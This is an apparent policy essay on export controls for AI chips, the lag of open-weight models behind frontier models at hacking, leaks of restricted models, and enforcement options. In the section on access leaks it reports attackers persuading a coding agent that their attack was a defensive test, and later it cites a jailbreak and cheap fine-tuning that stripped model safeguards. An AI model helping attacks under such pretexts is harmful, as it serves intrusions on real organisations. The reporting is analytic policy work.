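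| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. On the later date it scored 337, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag measured on the day of a major open-weight release therefore understates how far behind the open-weight leader usually is.

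The lag also depends on which models a user will accept. Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, and its 177-day lag was almost twice Kimi's. An organisation that refused to run Chinese models therefore had to use a model that was another three months behind.

Raschka's definition excludes restricted models, so he measures the lag only from a closed model's public release. His figures therefore underestimate how long a model like Mythos stays scarce. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the public frontier in general ability by 64 days, but it matched the restricted Mythos 5 at hacking 148 days after Mythos 5's release.

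General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Yet a joint British and American assessment found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at hacking. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tests of exploit development, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

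Several groups have measured the lag for particular kinds of task.

| What the test measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months on short tasks that test one skill, and by up to seven months on its ranges, where a model has to plan a long attack. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months. The furniture result comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

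Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For a dangerous ability, a secret test run by a government institute is therefore better evidence than the developer's published score.

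An analyst in July 2026 could have made two forecasts of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. One starts from Epoch AI's finding that the model was seven months ahead of trend. If closed models stayed on trend, they would typically reach its level in November 2026, and open-weight models would follow four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. The other adds the same four-to-seven-month lag to Mythos Preview's release date, which gives August to November 2026.

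The second forecast was right. It assumes that developers of open-weight models reproduce a sudden jump about as fast as ordinary progress, whereas the first assumes that they advance steadily whatever the leaders do. AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One correct forecast is weak evidence for a method, but followers do have the advantages of knowing that the ability is achievable and being able to train for it specifically, as Z.AI did. Some can also distil the leading models.

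### Developers that limit their own models

The developer of an open-weight model can keep a restricted model scarce for longer by delaying the release of its own weights or by making its own model less capable. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, giving only selected security partners access while it tested the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, arguing that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced defensive tools too.

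Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

That cut can be converted into days of progress. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro 99 days later, on 23 October. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points between the two. At a constant pace, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up took about 16 days to gain. Points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain, so the odds of success (successes divided by failures) give a more realistic estimate. Without the removal, the odds would have risen about 19-fold, and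 the removal cut them by a factor of 2.2. At a constant growth rate, that is about 27 days of progress.

Removing training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, but a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. The user can still train the model further on hacking material, and Moonshot cannot prevent that once the weights are public. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 also shows how much ability remained after the removal.

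### Why access can leak before ability spreads

Some outsiders may use a restricted model long before anyone matches it, because sharing a password takes minutes while building an equal model takes months.

The easiest way to reach a restricted model is through an ordinary account. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. Anthropic did not offer its models in China at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators persuaded the model it was carrying out defensive security tests, and that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

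A restricted release reduces this risk by keeping the number of users small. The chance of at least one leak depends on the number of organisations (n), the number of months (m) and the chance that any one organisation leaks access in a given month (p):

Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n × m</sup>

If p, each organisation's monthly chance of a leak, is 0.5%, five organisations have a 16% chance of at least one leak in seven months, and 50 organisations have an 83% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats each organisation's risk as independent. Even if every member is careful, a leak becomes much more likely as a programme for trusted users grows.

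Insiders have leaked weights as well as access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. The French developer Mistral gave a company early access to a model, and in January 2024 one of the company's employees leaked a compressed copy. Both developers had given weights to outsiders, whereas Project Glasswing's usage credits suggest that its partners run Mythos Preview on servers Anthropic controls. Stealing the weights would therefore probably require a breach of Anthropic or one of its cloud suppliers.

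Insiders at the developer are harder to exclude. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The files did not include a finished model, but the case shows that an employee can take valuable AI secrets from a large company despite its security.

The estimate should treat leaked accounts and stolen weights differently. Anthropic can close an account, so a leaked one gives a few people temporary access and leaves the model scarce for everyone else. Stolen weights end the scarcity permanently for whoever holds them. If a criminal publishes them, the analyst can date the event, as with LLaMA. An intelligence service would probably keep them secret, so the public estimate would be too long for the actor that matters most. Even a 1% monthly risk of such a theft adds up to about 7% over seven months.

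### The precedent of encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and users abroad soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. PGP's publishers later exported its source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

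The controls had more effect on ordinary products. American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with weak 40-bit encryption, which allows only about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such message in about eight days by trying keys on idle computers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Strong encryption was therefore scarce only briefly for anyone determined to find it, but much longer for people who used whatever their browser supplied. A restricted AI model can likewise stay scarce longer for someone who would use only a convenient app than for a skilled attacker.

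The comparison is weaker for substitution. Mathematicians had published the methods behind PGP, so a few capable programmers in any country could write an equivalent, but an equivalent of Mythos Preview requires an expensive training run and a large research team. On the other hand, a copied encryption program stayed useful for years, while a stolen model loses much of its advantage once open-weight models catch up.

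The other difference is the hardware required. PGP ran on a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that much hardware, and a cap on chips limits how many copies a buyer can run at once.

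Smaller models make this barrier much lower. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights would fit in the memory of four H100s, half of a standard server. Renting a server with eight H200s costs roughly $770 a day at the late-2025 price of about $4 an hour per chip. GLM-5.3's licence also lets cloud companies run the model for customers who have no chips.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 of compute each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. That sum would rent the eight-chip server for about 31 hours. The need for hardware therefore limits how many attacks someone can prepare at once far more than it limits who can prepare one.

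## Judging whether a cap lowers the risk

A cap can cost a buyer months of progress without making anyone safer, for instance if somebody else can cause the same harm with eight rented chips. An analyst can judge whether a delay is useful by asking five questions in order:

1. What harm should the cap prevent?
2. Who is able to cause it?
3. What is the least computing power or model access they need?
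4. How long does the cap keep them below that minimum?
5. What do defenders do with the time?

Policymakers often don't define the harm a cap is meant to reduce. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US officials never defined it precisely, so the government had no agreed standard of evidence to meet when it decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weaponised AI system includes any that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover good logistics software. A narrower description, such as criminals writing working attacks on browsers that users have not updated, is easier to test.

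The rental restrictions of November 2026 have a clearer target. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they should make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. But training a model doesn't cause harm by itself, so an analyst still has to say how someone would use the model to cause harm.

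### A state developer

Some harms depend on who is ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese company building a model like Claude Mythos Preview before any American company. The Chinese government could then have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before the defenders had an equal tool. Only a few developers could build such a model, and the minimum they need rises as the defenders' models improve.

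The table shows how many chips a 90-day training run needs, assuming the chips run at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed. It compares that number with the 2.53 million H100e that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, and with the 1.2 million they would have had without smuggling and foreign rental.

| Operations in the run | H100e needed | Share of 2.53 million | Share of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
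| 10<sup>26</sup> | 22,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 217,000 | 9% | 18% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.2 million | 86% | 181% |

A government determined to carry out one run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could find enough chips even if every leak were closed. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> would be barely possible with the leaks and impossible in 90 days without them. In practice, the shortage would matter for much smaller runs, because rival companies share the chips and use most of them for other work. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> would need 1.7 times as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates are in China's whole training pool.

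Even with partial leakage, a state developer therefore still has less than it would have had without the cap. By the earlier estimates, the remaining delay was roughly two to nine months.

The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix during it. If attackers could exploit 100 flaws and defenders fix ten a month, a five-month delay halves the number left to exploit. If defenders fix nothing, the same delay only postpones the attacks.

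Some defenders can work much faster with a strong model. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Firefox is a favourable case, since it has professional staff and updates itself on most computers. An operator of old industrial equipment might need years to install the same number of fixes. The defenders' advantage also came from having the model early, and a cap on China's chips doesn't by itself give them early access.

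### A small group

A criminal group needs only a few chips to attack unpatched software, and Ament and colleagues estimate that each attack takes about $1,000 of compute. No national limit can stop everyone from getting so few chips.

A chip cap can still protect against this group by delaying the release of the open-weight model the group needs. That protection ends when any other developer publishes an equally capable one. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in general ability. At that gap, a cap that delayed Chinese releases by five months, or even stopped them entirely, would have gained only about three months.

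A cap may also affect whether developers publish their weights, but the direction is unclear. Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, which would reduce the risk from small groups regardless of chip supply. But a developer with too few chips to serve its customers has a reason to publish, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware.

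Safeguards offer limited protection once the weights are public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. The same kind of attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. But a company that hosts its own model can inspect a customer's training data or stop offering customised versions, and it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

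Eventually the group may not need to rent a server. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. For this kind of harm, delaying the publication of weights by a few months, or removing dangerous training data, may do more good than a much larger effort to stop chip smuggling.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

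The cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. The drop was this fast because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

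An analyst can use these rates to estimate how long a high cost keeps a dangerous ability out of someone's reach:

Years of protection = ln(cost today ÷ what the person can pay) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a harmful project costs $1 million today and a group can spend $10,000. The table also shows what a cap adds if it doubles the price the group pays.

| Yearly fall in cost | Months until the group can afford it | Months added by doubling the price |
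|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 13 | 1.9 |
| 13-fold | 22 | 3.2 |
| 4.7-fold | 36 | 5.4 |

Even a cap that doubled the price would therefore delay the group by only a few months. The delay could be longer for real projects than for test questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires repeated attempts, checking and human approval, and the cost of these probably falls more slowly. The cheapest model may also be a closed one that refuses the request, in which case the group would have to wait for a cheap open-weight model. How fast costs fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

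Falling costs don't necessarily shrink a lead, because the leader benefits from them too. Tabarrok (2026) uses this reasoning in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* to argue that open models threaten frontier companies less than they seem to. Suppose a task needs 1,000 chips today and 77 a year from now. A developer with 100 chips can't do it today but can in a year. By then, a developer with 1,000 chips can run about 13 copies of the task at once, and still has ten times as much computing power as the smaller developer.

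A cap can keep working for years against a rival who has to be ahead to cause harm, as long as the gap in computing power lasts. It gives only temporary protection against someone who needs just a fixed level of ability, and it hardly changes when that protection ends.

### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic wants the US government to close the routes that Chinese developers use to obtain chips and model outputs. It argues that more chips also help developers find better methods, because they can run more experiments. As models take over more AI research, an early advantage in chips should therefore grow. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to transform economies and military power.

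The American lead is shorter now. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated the lead at six to nine months in July 2026. Chhabra said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models, which would mean that distillation shortened the lead by roughly six to nine months. A threefold saving in compute would have about the same effect under the earlier delay formula, although that formula probably overstates the gain.

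The earlier estimates make the lower half of Anthropic's range plausible. Ending all smuggling and rental would lengthen a seven-month lag by about five months, to 12. If a fifth of the lost computing power came back by other routes, the increase would be less than four months. A lead of 18 months or more would also require stopping most distillation. In November 2026 the US government and American developers began to restrict both chip access and distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the effect on Chinese developers as sudden and severe. The time between those developers' next major releases will be better evidence than either side's forecasts.

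Anthropic also expects a longer lead over China to make AI development safer, since companies in a close race are more likely to skip precautions. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. But a longer lead would not slow the race among American companies.

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS working paper on smuggling, argues that the government has hardly tested what well-funded enforcement could do, since smugglers' profits exceed the export control agency's enforcement budget. One supporter of the controls told The Cipher Brief that they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese developers even with the current level of smuggling. The high prices of restricted servers in China support this claim.

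Opponents say the United States loses too much in exchange for that delay. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but considers the loss of the whole Chinese market worse than the problem it solves, because American chipmakers lose revenue they could spend on research and Huawei gains customers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, question the point about Huawei. They found that permission to sell H200s would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips. Beijing's later limits on H200 imports fit their view.

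Brookings suggests that whether a cap lowers the risk depends on how soon AI far beyond human ability arrives. If it is not close, looser controls may be right, because a short lead in models is worth less than a lasting share of the world market. A 12-month lead matters far more if such AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. Much of the disagreement about export controls is about when it will arrive.

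### Whether China already has enough computing power

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in a podcast interview that China could already build frontier AI. He said China had cheap energy and made 60% or more of the world's "mainstream chips", and asked why it couldn't "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together".

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that mainstream chips include those in car engines and washing machines, and that such chips are useless for training AI. Even AI chips are hard to combine in large numbers. Eight Nvidia B200s can read their own memories at a combined 64 terabytes a second but exchange data with each other at only 14.4 terabytes a second. During training, chips regularly stop to share results. If a developer replaces a few fast chips with many slow ones, these exchanges take more time, and beyond some point extra chips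 add nothing.

ChinaTalk gives the example of two imaginary countries that each own computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. One has about 1.55 million chips, with the fastest concentrated in a few large data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of models.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by an index that includes memory and connections, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. This supports the emphasis on memory and connections. The newest chips, which China finds hardest to get, have therefore improved more than their H100e ratings suggest.

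Huang also ignored the limit on the number of chips. Huawei cannot make ten times as many Ascends while it is short of memory, however much electricity China has. His claim is more convincing when the concern is a fixed level of ability. China clearly has enough chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a harm that requires no larger run is already within its reach. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a stake in the argument, since it wants to sell chips to China.

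Some US lawmakers have also moved from limiting total computing power to limiting the performance of each chip. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, first proposed capping China's AI computing power at 10% of America's. His later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. If China's best chip were the Ascend 910C and TPP were the only measure, the ceiling would be about 13,300, which an H200 would exceed by almost a fifth.

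### Whether computing power is the right thing to limit

Gupta and Reddie object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, running on small Nvidia processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Chinese researchers have published a set of images for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Neither use needs a large language model, so a threshold for frontier chips misses both. Gupta and Reddie recommend regularly testing what systems can do instead of inferring the danger from the hardware.

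Their examples show that a chip cap cannot prevent every military use of AI, but not that it fails against harms that require frontier models, such as finding large numbers of unknown software flaws. Tests of ability also come too late for some purposes, because a government can test a model only after someone has trained it, whereas it can refuse a chip licence beforehand. The two approaches work better together, with officials using test results to decide which abilities justify a chip threshold and when to change it.

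Gomes objects that people who lose access to supervised services move to unsupervised ones. They may download open-weight models, buy smuggled chips or turn to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that some use continues despite bans, but it does not measure whether that use causes more harm than the original use would have.

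Whether a cap lowers the risk depends on how much it cuts total use and how much more dangerous hidden use is than supervised use. Suppose a ban cuts total use by 60% and all the remaining use becomes hidden. Harm rises only if each hidden use is, on average, more than 2.5 times as dangerous as a supervised one. For students and hobbyists using a resold chatbot, supervision was probably preventing little harm. For a company training a frontier model, the loss of computing power is likely to matter more than the loss of supervision, because cloud companies rarely monitored their customers. Gomes's argument is most persuasive for users in between, such as a small company that replaces a well-protected service with a downloaded model anyone can alter.

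### What a cap costs

Much of the burden of a cap falls on harmless users. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models within days of their release, and American users lost access too as a result of the order. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

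Restrictions are a greater burden for countries with few alternatives. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that 30 of those offer AI chips. A hospital or university elsewhere has to use foreign services or run a small open-weight model. Narrow exemptions can reduce this burden. For example, the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems because US officials do not consider them the same kind of threat.

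A cap can also shift users towards models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while American comparison models complied with 8%. The test does not show that export controls or distillation caused the difference, since DeepSeek chose how much effort to spend on safety. But every customer who switches from a blocked American model to one like R1-0528 is still moving to a model with weaker safeguards.

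China may also retaliate. The day after the US government announced the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry did not say what they would be, so an analyst can estimate the harm only as a range, which should include lost cooperation on AI safety as well as lost trade.

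### Ways to reduce leakage

Each enforcement measure closes some routes and makes others more attractive.

| Measure | Route it mainly closes | Where demand may go |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on chip buyers | Purchases through subsidiaries and front companies | Rental from foreign-owned clouds |
| Checks on a chip's location | Smuggling of new chips | Rental, or older chips without the feature |
| More investigators | Smuggling through brokers | Rental and domestic chips |
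| Rental with monitoring | Secret large training runs | Smuggled chips and unmonitored clouds |
| Penalties on tolerant countries | Smuggling hubs and unlicensed rental | Countries with no penalties yet |

Exporters already have to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered before they ship advanced chips (Greenberg Traurig). BIS also makes customer checks a condition of its new licences for China (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

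These checks work only if sellers know the rules and expect officials to enforce them. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers from official guidance issued in May 2026 that American companies may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for more than a year. FDD gives no number, so the sales could range from a few servers to a major source of supply. The guidance also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, which limits how much computing power a late correction can remove.

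Developers run similar checks on people who use their models. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation every week. If so, Anthropic is clearly finding these accounts, but new ones must be very easy to open. Checking identity or payment before granting access would make accounts harder to open, but would also cause honest customers some inconvenience.

Chip-location checks would help most with smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where the rules allow, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One way is to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000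 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but investigators would be alerted that it had stopped replying. With this check, they could have started looking for Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips as soon as the replies stopped, instead of reconstructing the loss from import records. The check would not reveal that a customer in Shanghai was using a chip in Johor, and it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. Gomes proposes chips that also record large training runs, but acknowledges that older hardware would be a problem for years.

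More investigators would raise the risk to smugglers. In the earlier example, officials seized one chip in ten, and a smuggler needed to charge $40,000 to break even. If officials seized one in five, the break-even price would rise to $48,750, and a buyer with a fixed budget would get 18% fewer chips. If they seized one in two, the price would be $96,000, and the buyer would get 58% fewer chips than in the original example. A modest increase in seizures therefore achieves little, although prison sentences for the organisers might deter more than these sums suggest.

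Monitored rental instead gives buyers a lawful route that officials can watch. Gomes expects monitored and subsidised clouds to keep most users under supervision, though not those who want to avoid it. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 22,000 H100s for three months, so a single cloud company hosting it would almost certainly notice. If a customer divided the work among several companies, they would have to share information to detect it. Monitoring is much less effective against a small group, because using eight chips for a day or two to write one software attack looks like ordinary programming.

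Since November 2026, US policy has favoured restricting rental over monitoring it. BIS also says it may use import restrictions or tougher chip licensing to punish countries that tolerate evasion. That could make Malaysia or Thailand more willing to investigate, because leakage would then hurt them too. It could also push brokers towards countries with less trade to lose.

The best combination of measures depends on the harm. Against a state developer, location checks and limits on large rentals work well together because each closes a route the other leaves open. Against a small group, the same money would probably do more good if spent on fixing software faster and testing open-weight models for safety before release.
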